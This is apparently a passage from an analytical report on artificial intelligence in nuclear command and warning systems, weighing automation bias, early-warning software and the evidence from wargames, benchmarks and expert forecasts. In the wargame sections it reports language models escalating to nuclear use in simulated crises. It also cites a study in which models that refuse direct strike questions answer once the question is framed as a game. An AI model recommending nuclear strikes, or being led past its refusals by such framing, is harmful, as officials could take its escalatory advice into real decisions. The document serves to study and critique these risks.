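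AI could also route messages, find new paths when links fail and confirm who sent an order. This would make a president's order more likely to get through after an attack, which serves the "always" half of the always/never requirement. An error could delay or misdirect an order, but is less likely than a false warning to give anyone a reason to launch.

Early warning is harder to classify. The 2025 workshop listed it among the low-stakes uses, at least where rule-based software merges streams of data. Participants in the 2026 meeting, however, said that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of accidental error. The later view seems sounder, because a warning sets the launch procedure in motion and the people who receive it have only minutes to check whether it is true.

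Participants at both meetings ranked advice to leaders among the most dangerous uses, and those at the 2025 workshop also considered planning high-risk. Software that drafted a president's menu of options could influence the choice without anyone noticing. But planners do most of their work in peacetime, when experts can spend months checking a draft. Participants at the 2025 workshop also heard that AI is safer where people can check its output without time pressure, and more dangerous where its output supports a rapid decision that nobody can check. This is a more useful test than how close the AI is to the launch decision. By this test, an AI-drafted war plan may be less dangerous than an AI-generated warning, although the plan has more to do with launching weapons.

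Any such ranking leaves out systems that are not formally part of NC3. Intelligence software and conventional sensors also shape what leaders believe about an enemy, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI was involved. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, then write an assessment that goes into a briefing on nuclear options without any mention of the model.

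*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article in The New Republic, raises a related concern about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before anyone fires them. It argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict launches. If so, the danger is considerable, because predictions depend on ambiguous signs of preparation rather than the heat that satellites can detect from a missile in flight. A wrong prediction could lead to an attack on another state's nuclear forces.

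### Why adoption has been slow

Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon in June 2026 is the best recent support for the sceptics. Scharre has no obvious reason to play the subject down, since he argued at the CSIS debate that the technology was far too unreliable for nuclear decision-making. Singer, in AI Frontiers, also quotes a study's forecast that AI will have no "material impact" on nuclear command and control.

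US Strategic Command's statements are less reassuring. In late 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan rightly quotes the testimony as a model statement of human control, but it also describes a plan to use AI in decision support. That plan is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view that no state intends to bring AI into formal nuclear decision-making.

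Participants in the 2025 workshop with government experience gave several reasons for the slow pace of adoption. The military would have to replace very old computers before it could add AI. Military technology start-ups had few finished products to sell, and Congress had not clearly set money aside for them. They said people who work on NC3 are also unwilling to take risks with it. Other participants answered that leaders are often keener on AI than the people below them.

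Of the reasons adoption has been slow, only the unwillingness to take risks is likely to last. Modernisation will remove the old computers, and money and products can arrive quickly once there is demand. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. The slow pace so far is good evidence about the present level of risk, but weaker evidence about risk in the 2030s.

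### Russia, Britain and France

Outsiders cannot compile a comparable list for the other nuclear-armed states. Public information about Russian nuclear automation consists mostly of material on Perimeter and Poseidon and some speculation about uncrewed bombers. None of it shows whether Russia's warning radars and satellites use machine learning.

Britain and France have promised human control, but there is little public information about where they might use AI short of a launch decision. All of Britain's nuclear weapons and most of France's are on submarines, which can wait out an attack, so the two countries have less reason than the United States or Russia to want faster warning. That suggests a weaker motive but doesn't show what they have bought. Shanahan adds that in some other nuclear-armed states, the line between nuclear and other systems is even less clear than in the United States.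 An assurance that AI is not in "nuclear" systems may therefore mean less there.

### What the Chinese procurement requests show

There is more evidence on China, although sceptics have made too much of it. Singer wrote that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" among the more than 9,000 Chinese military requests covered in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That claim is not in the study, whose account of the requests contains no finding on whether the Chinese military asked for AI systems for nuclear command.

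Probasco and colleagues collected requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out those related to AI, had a model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, with the Chinese originals available. They looked for projects in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and mostly left satellites, robotics and autonomous vehicles for later studies. They did not count the requests by task, because many were too vague to classify.

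The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and the military seems to have published the requests partly to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it. A government that wanted AI in its nuclear command system would more likely give a secret contract to a state-owned defence company.

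Still, if Singer is right that the requests include no nuclear projects, that is modest evidence that China was not widely experimenting with AI for nuclear decisions in 2023 and 2024, though it reveals very little about secret programmes. The army was surprisingly open in the requests about other sensitive subjects, including tracking satellites as possible targets, offensive cyber operations and producing deepfakes, so it might also have revealed an interest in nuclear command.

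Singer cites the study as reassurance about launch decisions, but the same documents are better evidence for a different worry, that the Chinese military wants AI advice on international crises. They include requests for software that would follow news and social media around the world, predict the "future direction" of events and help commanders plan their response. Probasco and colleagues think such systems may appeal to the military because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. They warn that relying too heavily on the systems could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

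### How reliance on software weakens a human check

Small steps can matter if they change how carefully people check what they see. Automation bias can occur even when a machine has no authority. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it with a monitoring task in a simulated flight. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that watched the systems and recommended actions, while others had no aid.

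Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task, according to the summary Horowitz quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and other available, completely accurate indicators.

In nuclear warning, the first mistake would be to miss an attack or a broken sensor because the software raised no alarm. The second would be to report an attack because the software reported one, even though the radar screens were empty. Only the second could easily start a war by accident. It is also the more troubling result of the experiment, because the participants had the right information and did not act on it. Giving a warning crew more sensors would therefore not necessarily prevent this mistake.

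Participants in the simulated flight had far less at stake than a nuclear warning officer, and Horowitz points out that militaries have strong reasons to train such officers against automation bias. But trained soldiers have made similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. At the CSIS debate, Scharre said that the humans in the loop were only nominally in control because they did not understand a complex, highly automated machine operating in unfamiliar conditions.

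The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a Patriot crew has to decide very quickly and alone. In American nuclear warning, comparing infrared with radar data protects against misplaced trust by a single crew. That protection would be weaker if one program combined the data for everybody, because a mistake in the program would mislead all the people who were supposed to catch it.

Knowledge of AI seems to reduce automation bias. In research with Lauren Kahn, Horowitz found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it and more prone to the bias. He compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. A military can teach its warning officers about AI, but presidents and their closest advisers are harder to prepare because they have little time for training and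 would depend on the system only in an emergency.

### What Petrov knew that the sensors did not record

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates what a person can add. The warning system reported five incoming American missiles. As Scharre tells it, Stanislav Petrov wondered why there were only five, since a surprise attack should have involved an overwhelming number. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often malfunctions. He was drawing on his understanding of nuclear strategy and his experience with equipment, neither of which was in the sensor data.

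Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that Petrov prevented a war. His superiors would have had to believe a report of an attack, and the leadership would have had to act on it. But he did stop a false alarm early, before it reached people who would have had less time to assess it and more reason to be afraid.

Scharre concluded in January 2025 that AI does not understand context. This is now a weak objection to the best language models, which can explain why a first strike is unlikely to consist of only five missiles. It applies more strongly to narrow programs that classify objects by speed and shape, the kind companies have been developing for missile warning.

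The story also points to a problem with gradual adoption. Petrov doubted the machine partly because it was new. An officer who had seen a better system work correctly every day for ten years would have less reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

### The case for better warning software

Petrov needed to be sceptical because the warning system was bad, and supporters of AI would rather improve the system. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. Agahi says the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors might be especially valuable, since technical failures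 have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Scharre's main objection, that there is no training data from a nuclear war, applies less to detecting a launch than to judging what it means. Armies and space agencies often launch missiles and rockets, so there is plenty of data on what a launch looks like. Machine learning may therefore become good at identifying missiles but remain untested at judging whether they are part of an attack.

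Supporters also say that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Mineiro argued that every minute machines save in identifying a missile and calculating its path gives the president another minute to think. Horowitz agrees that this is possible, and that the extra time could allow more deliberate reasoning instead of a snap judgement. The gain would probably be small, because satellites already detect a launch within minutes, but even two more minutes would help a president who has less than ten to decide.

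Leaders might not spend the extra minutes thinking. Participants in the 2025 workshop discussed the possibility that AI would shorten decision time, because fast analysis encourages fast choices. At the 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that delay is useful in a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contact. General Cotton's promise to "accelerate decision-making" suggests that the military may value speed for its own sake. The 2025 participants also pointed out that governments can gain time without AI, for instance by changing their nuclear doctrine. A president who did not plan to retaliate before the warheads landed would need faster warning much less.

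If a warning system produces f false alarms a year, and the people checking them pass on a share m as real, then f × m false alarms get through each year. Better software reduces f, while automation bias increases m.

Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms a year and its crew forwards one in 100. One false alarm gets through every ten years. New software cuts the number of false alarms to two a year, but the crew has come to trust it and now forwards one in ten. One then gets through every five years, so the danger has doubled even though the software produces fewer false alarms. The new system would reduce the danger only if the crew forwarded fewer than one false alarm in 20.

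These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the military knows the real ones. But in this example, the new system would have passed a test that counted the program's errors and ignored the crew's behaviour, so neither side can win the argument by describing only the software or only the people.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz offers a theory of how m might change over time. He describes three stages in the relationship between how well a technology works and how well people think it works.

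In the first stage, people expect too much of the technology, adopt it before it is ready, and stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. Officers may leave too much of the warning task to an algorithm, or leaders may take risks in a crisis because they overrate AI surveillance.

After some disappointments, people stop trusting the technology and expect too little of it, even as it keeps improving. Horowitz's example is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well. In a warning centre, the danger at this stage is that officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

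With enough knowledge and experience, people's expectations of a technology come to match reality, which Horowitz calls calibration. He does not claim that every technology goes through all three stages, and he thinks an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He also suggests that slightly too much distrust might be good in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

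The theory partly supports gradual adoption, because slow adoption lets people learn before much depends on the software. It also shows that pace is a poor measure of safety. Horowitz expects the greatest risk when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems. That could happen in one part of NC3 while the rest stayed the same.

Calibration requires experience of the cases that matter, and in nuclear warning those cases almost never occur, a further problem that Horowitz does not discuss. A crew can see its software correctly identify thousands of test launches without learning how it would perform in a war, with an enemy jamming sensors and feeding them false signals. Scharre warned the CSIS audience about systems like this, which seem reliable in peacetime and fail in a crisis. Their operators would believe they had reached the third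 stage when they were still in the first.

### Nobody has agreed how to judge the next step

The best argument for going slowly is that people can examine each step before taking the next, but to do this they need a standard for judging it. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing proposals to use AI in NC3, or for comparing them with alternatives. The meeting was unclassified, so the Pentagon may have had internal criteria that participants could not discuss. But people from the executive branch, Congress and the national security community attended, and some of them would probably have known of a well-established standard if one had existed.

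A year later the Federation of American Scientists reported that testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. Policymakers often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them. AI developers often knew too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their systems would behave in them.

Shanahan explains why approving each system separately might not be enough, even with good standards. An error in one model can spread to others that use its output, and models that work well alone may behave unpredictably together. An official who separately approves a maintenance tool, a data-fusion program and a language model for intelligence summaries has not examined what happens when all three contribute to the same briefing.

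In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of a country's nuclear and related systems, which look for ways the systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems largely behaved as their designers intended and that engineers could test them adequately, but with AI both assumptions may fail. Reviews are needed even where states promise human control, because it is unclear how much control people have if they depend on AI assessments or must work at a pace set by AI.

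Such reviews would suit gradual adoption because they would assess the combined effect of many small changes. They would also produce some of the missing evidence, such as how often crews accept a false alarm from software they trust. But each government would have to review itself, honestly and mostly in secret. The United States could probably do this. An independent review of nuclear command is much harder to imagine in Russia, China or North Korea, where outsiders know least about how AI is already being used.

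## Do simulated crises and expert judgements measure the risk they are cited for?

Outsiders cannot watch a nuclear command staff at work, but anyone can ask a commercial language model to play a president in a crisis, and researchers have done so many times. Their results have led to some of the most alarming headlines about AI and nuclear weapons. The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers.

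### Payne's tournament

The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. They played as two fictional countries that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader prone to dramatic gestures. Payne wrote seven crises, including a test of alliance loyalty, a race for rare minerals and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

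On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored each action, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only the verbal descriptions.

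The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won. A nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three steps higher on the menu.

### What the 95% counts

The widely quoted 95% is a share of games, and the paper uses it for two different things. In 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and shows of force. In 95% of the games, at least one side also reached the level that Payne calls tactical use, with a score of 450 or more. (Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield.)

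The table shows how often the games, and each model within its own 14 games, reached each level.

| Highest level reached was at least | All games, either side | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | at most 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

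Even the figure for tactical use may be a little too high. Two of the actions that score above 450 are threats to destroy cities, so a model could pass the tactical level without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat when no one had yet used a nuclear weapon.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so in the crisis where each side believed the other was about to strike. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. The title of a forum post about the experiment, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, fairly describes the result, though the accidents came from Payne's own rule.

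The models reached the tactical nuclear level or above in a much smaller share of their decisions than of their games. They made about 650 decisions. Payne counts 28 at that level or above before a game's final turn, and the final turns could add at most 42 more, so the share is between about 4% and 11%. Nuclear actions of any kind, mostly signalling, made up at least 40% of decisions.

The two ways of counting differ because a game contains many choices. If each choice has a probability q of crossing the tactical level, the probability that at least one of n choices crosses it is

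1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If q is 10%, about 96% of games will include a crossing. This treats the choices as independent, which they were not, since one strike made another more likely. For somebody worried about nuclear war, the share of games is arguably the better measure, because one use is enough. But that share also depends on how many turns the designer allows.

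### From the paper to the headlines

King's College London's press release uses the 95% figure in two ways. Its title, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling, and the text adds that tactical use was less common. The release then quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use.

Others mostly repeated the stronger version. *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary in which the models chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. Singer, who thinks such studies distract from the real danger, wrote in AI Frontiers that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Most readers would take that to mean 95% of decisions.

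Some coverage claimed more than the data supports. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), all the models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in fewer than two-thirds of its games, and in only 17% of its games without a deadline. A New York Post headline called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", which Singer considers accurate. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot support a comparison with humans.

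The effect of deadlines received less attention than it deserved. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in every game, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes AI decision-making as "naturally prone to escalation", which doesn't account for how much the same model changed from one kind of crisis to another. Payne concedes that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

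The alarm in press coverage was already present in Payne's abstract, which states that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, was "no impediment" to escalation by the models. Later in the paper, Payne cautions that nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, that the scenarios are deliberately artificial, and that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every finding. Payne also expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have.

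### How much did the rules decide?

Singer mainly objects that such experiments give a model a role no government has offered it. This is true, so the 95% does not estimate the probability of anything outside the game. The model's behaviour could still be informative if it reflected a lasting tendency. A more serious objection is that the game itself may have produced the behaviour.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A side that made a concession while its opponent held firm lost territory. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which was sensible play under these rules, though Payne calls it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Another rule reduced the value of threats against cities until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne meant this to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting, but it also gave a player who relied on such threats a reason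 to use a tactical weapon.

The briefings also encouraged nuclear use. In the crisis over an expected nuclear attack, each side read that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that then launches may only be doing what its instructions suggest, and a human officer given the same briefing might also launch.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, found evidence that the goals of AI players affect escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players wrote their own moves instead of picking them from a menu, and at first they also set their own aims. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then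 told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying one feature at a time. The experiment would cost little, and it is odd that people have argued so much without running it.

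If goals do turn out to be the cause, the finding would be less reassuring than it might seem. Governments in a crisis have goals, and an official who asks an AI for help would probably tell it what the country wants, much as League and Dawson did.

A rival explanation is that the models learn to escalate from the texts they are trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while their private doubts seldom reach the internet. If so, the tendency to escalate is part of the model and would also appear in other kinds of work.

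Neither the rules alone nor a tendency shared by all models can explain why models behaved so differently in simulated crises. Under identical rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling, whereas two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn of another.

Even using a game affects the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called "oranium". This suggests that a model's choices in a game are a poor guide to what it would tell an official who asked directly. An official could also call the question an exercise, so refusals are not a reliable safeguard.

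Finally, a language model faces no real consequences if its country is destroyed in a simulated crisis. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao suggests in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that models may not understand stakes as people perceive them. But human players in wargames don't face real consequences either, and League and Dawson note that games bias people towards action too. Wargames with human players therefore need the same caution, although officials have relied on them for decades.

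### The same decisions without the game

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, removed the opponent, the score and the clock. It used 151 short scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The study put different real countries in the position of the deciding state and, in some versions, added sentences to raise the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

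In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude made none.

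Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers here. Some of that gap arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers. By the formula above, a 2% chance at each of 31 choices would produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games. The rest presumably comes from the opponent, the deadlines and the scoring. Someone could selectively cite results from the same model to claim that AI readily uses nuclear weapons or that it almost never does.

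The answers were also unstable. All five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers who asked the same question might therefore get different advice, which is a practical danger whichever kind of option the model chooses more often.

Across all models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues sensibly do not call this difference a bias, because the two countries have different forces and doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible had less effect than critics of such experiments might expect. It clearly raised the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by at most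 8 percentage points.

The benchmark is better than a tournament for comparing models, but it leaves out much of what a government can do in a crisis, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. It also has no human baseline showing how often experts would pick a nuclear threat from the same five options, so nobody can say whether 23% is high.

Two experiments from 2024 had already raised these questions. As Jensen and colleagues summarise them, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of fictional nations and found that most escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, though rarely to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The second study gave its human players no nuclear options, so its results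 only weakly support the claim that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

### Could a model's leanings reach a leader?

Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) accepts that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" but argues that the findings matter because models are starting to support human strategists. An aide may ask a model to list the options in a crisis, or an analyst may ask it what the enemy will do next. If the model consistently treats a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary option, a briefing that people wrote and signed could do the same.

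Parts of this chain already exist. For a January policy brief, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate wars under different nuclear postures, running each scenario 100 times. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that tested AI in the role of the adversary, with defence attachés from NATO countries taking part. Zhao told New Scientist that major powers already use AI in wargaming, but that it is uncertain how far they have brought it into real military decisions.

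AI may also add to the danger without calling for a strike, by making planners more confident that a nuclear war would stay limited. Keay, whose own simulations drew on the work at King's, writes for RUSI that nuclear use in them was usually limited and that conflicts often ended in a stalemate or a pause. He presents this as exploration rather than prediction, and says that exercises with people led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most likely. But a planner who reads that a model kept nuclear war limited in most of several hundred runs may find it easier to recommend a small strike. More runs would not show how a real enemy would respond because, as League and Dawson argue, repeating a simulation with one model measures that model very precisely but does not remove its bias.

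To show that models' leanings reach leaders, researchers would need a record of what nuclear staffs use models for, which governments mostly keep secret. They would also have to test the systems with the staffs' own instructions and documents, because these systems may behave differently from the public versions. Jensen and colleagues call for such tests, and for experts to answer the benchmark's questions as a baseline.

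The most useful missing evidence is how people respond to a model's advice. Researchers could give experienced officers the same crisis and randomly assign them to work without AI, with a model that tends to escalate, or with one that tends towards restraint. If the groups made different recommendations, that would show that a model's leanings affect staff advice. A second stage could test whether the differences remained after review by a superior who knew nothing about the model. Automation bias makes some influence likely, but an officer might also reject a memo that casually proposed a nuclear strike and trust the software less afterwards. Without such experiments, the argument about staff advice is plausible but largely untested.

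### What experts can say about an event nobody has seen

The other common source of evidence is expert judgement. An early example is *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It drew on workshops in which specialists in AI and nuclear security considered developments up to 2040. The participants disagreed about what AI would be able to do and how dangerous it would be. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could strain strategic stability by 2040 even if the technology progressed only modestly. People still cite the paper as a warning, but it identified ways things might go wrong without estimating how likely they were.

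For numerical estimates, we have to rely on a survey about nuclear war in general. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, published forecasts by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events). They estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Participants took the task seriously, spending a median of nine hours on it and writing about 4,200 words of explanation each.

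The survey was not specific to AI, so neither number shows how much AI adds to the danger. To measure that, researchers would have to ask for two forecasts, one assuming that militaries adopt AI in some stated way and one assuming that they do not. The difference between those forecasts might well be smaller than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The experts know more about nuclear forces, but people who believe nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to study it. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events, but mostly over periods of a few years or less. Neither group has a record of predicting wars between nuclear powers that kill millions, because there have been none.

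Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. They read the same books, attend the same conferences and know the same few stories about false alarms, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, then the average of n experts is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 110 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. The true correlation is unknown, but even at 0.1 the 110 would count for only about nine.

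Expert judgement is still useful for finding dangers that one person would miss and for ruling out ideas that fail for technical reasons. If submariners, radar engineers and former launch officers all find a pathway plausible, it deserves attention. But their agreement doesn't establish whether the pathway adds 0.01% or 1% to the annual risk. Experts could earn more trust by forecasting nearer events, such as whether a nuclear-armed state will announce by a given date that its warning system uses machine learning, because others could check how often they were right.

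### Missing evidence supports neither side

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz concedes that the evidence so far hardly supports even a weak claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. This is a problem both for people who cite a simulation as proof of danger and for those who cite the weakness of simulations as proof of safety.

Years without a nuclear catastrophe would not settle the matter soon either. Suppose the median expert is right that the risk of one is about 0.25% a year, and AI then doubles it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the next 20 years would fall from about 95% to about 90%. Avoiding one would be by far the most likely outcome in both cases, so it would hardly help distinguish them. Sceptics therefore cannot cite the absence of any AI-related nuclear disaster so far as evidence that the risk is low.

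Conversely, those who warn of high risk can't show that a danger is large by pointing out that nobody can rule it out. Nor is a vivid scenario more probable because it is the only one available. Someone who starts out believing that AI adds almost nothing to the risk of nuclear war and someone who believes it doubles the risk could both read everything Payne and Jensen have published and reasonably keep their opinions. Their estimates would come almost entirely from their initial assumptions.

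Evidence about the separate steps is easier to get because it doesn't require a nuclear war. Researchers can test whether officers follow bad advice, and engineers can test whether sensors find a submarine whose crew is trying to hide it.

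## Do funding and publicity push the findings towards alarm?

Who funds the research matters because people who cannot measure a danger themselves have to trust those who study it. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that "millions of dollars in research grants" have gone to scores of projects on AI's tendency towards nuclear war, and he names ten funders. Three are US government bodies: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The others are the AI company Anthropic, the research institute RAND and five private grant-makers: MacArthur, Carnegie, Smith Richardson, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Singer adds that the wider study of AI as a threat to human existence has received "multiple billions of dollars" at leading universities.

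Singer argues that a story familiar from films, in which a computer starts a nuclear war, has too much influence on what researchers study and what governments discuss. He would rather see grants for work on arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. He objects to the choice of subject and doesn't accuse anyone of reaching a conclusion for money. The claim that money makes the findings more alarming than the evidence warrants is stronger and would need different proof.

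### What the grants were for

Public records support the word "millions". In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. The money also covered biology, cyber security and autonomous weapons, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024).

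Carnegie publishes more detail. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) and its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) list 27 grants from the foundation and its partners, worth about $11.4 million. Only three of the descriptions mention AI, for a total of $1.35 million:

- $500,000 to the Arms Control Association and two partners, for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations
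- $450,000 to Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding group, for a simulation that uses AI to test ways of calming a crisis
- $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology, for a programme that teaches nuclear specialists about AI.

Four more grants, worth $2 million, are for work on "emerging and disruptive technologies" in general, which may include AI.

None of the 27 descriptions mentions a machine deciding to launch. One of the larger grants went to the Federation of American Scientists and a British partner to study whether new technology can find mobile missiles and submarines, a danger that doesn't depend on automated launch. Singer's charge about the choice of subject therefore looks weak for Carnegie's recent grants. It may be stronger for other funders, but he gives no amounts for any of them.

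Singer's "billions" figure is for existential risk, and even if it is right, it is almost no evidence of how much is spent on AI and nuclear weapons. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a database of peace and security grants to estimate that private donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues of every kind. At that rate, they would need more than 20 years to spend $1 billion.

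### MacArthur's exit and the money since

The MacArthur Foundation no longer funds the nuclear field. It gave the field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), and closed the programme in 2024 after a last round of about $30 million. The programme's main goal had been to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles, but the board decided that there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The last round had four themes: bringing new people into the field, rethinking deterrence, the security risks of nuclear power, and support for established organisations. AI was not among them, although some grantees may have worked on it.

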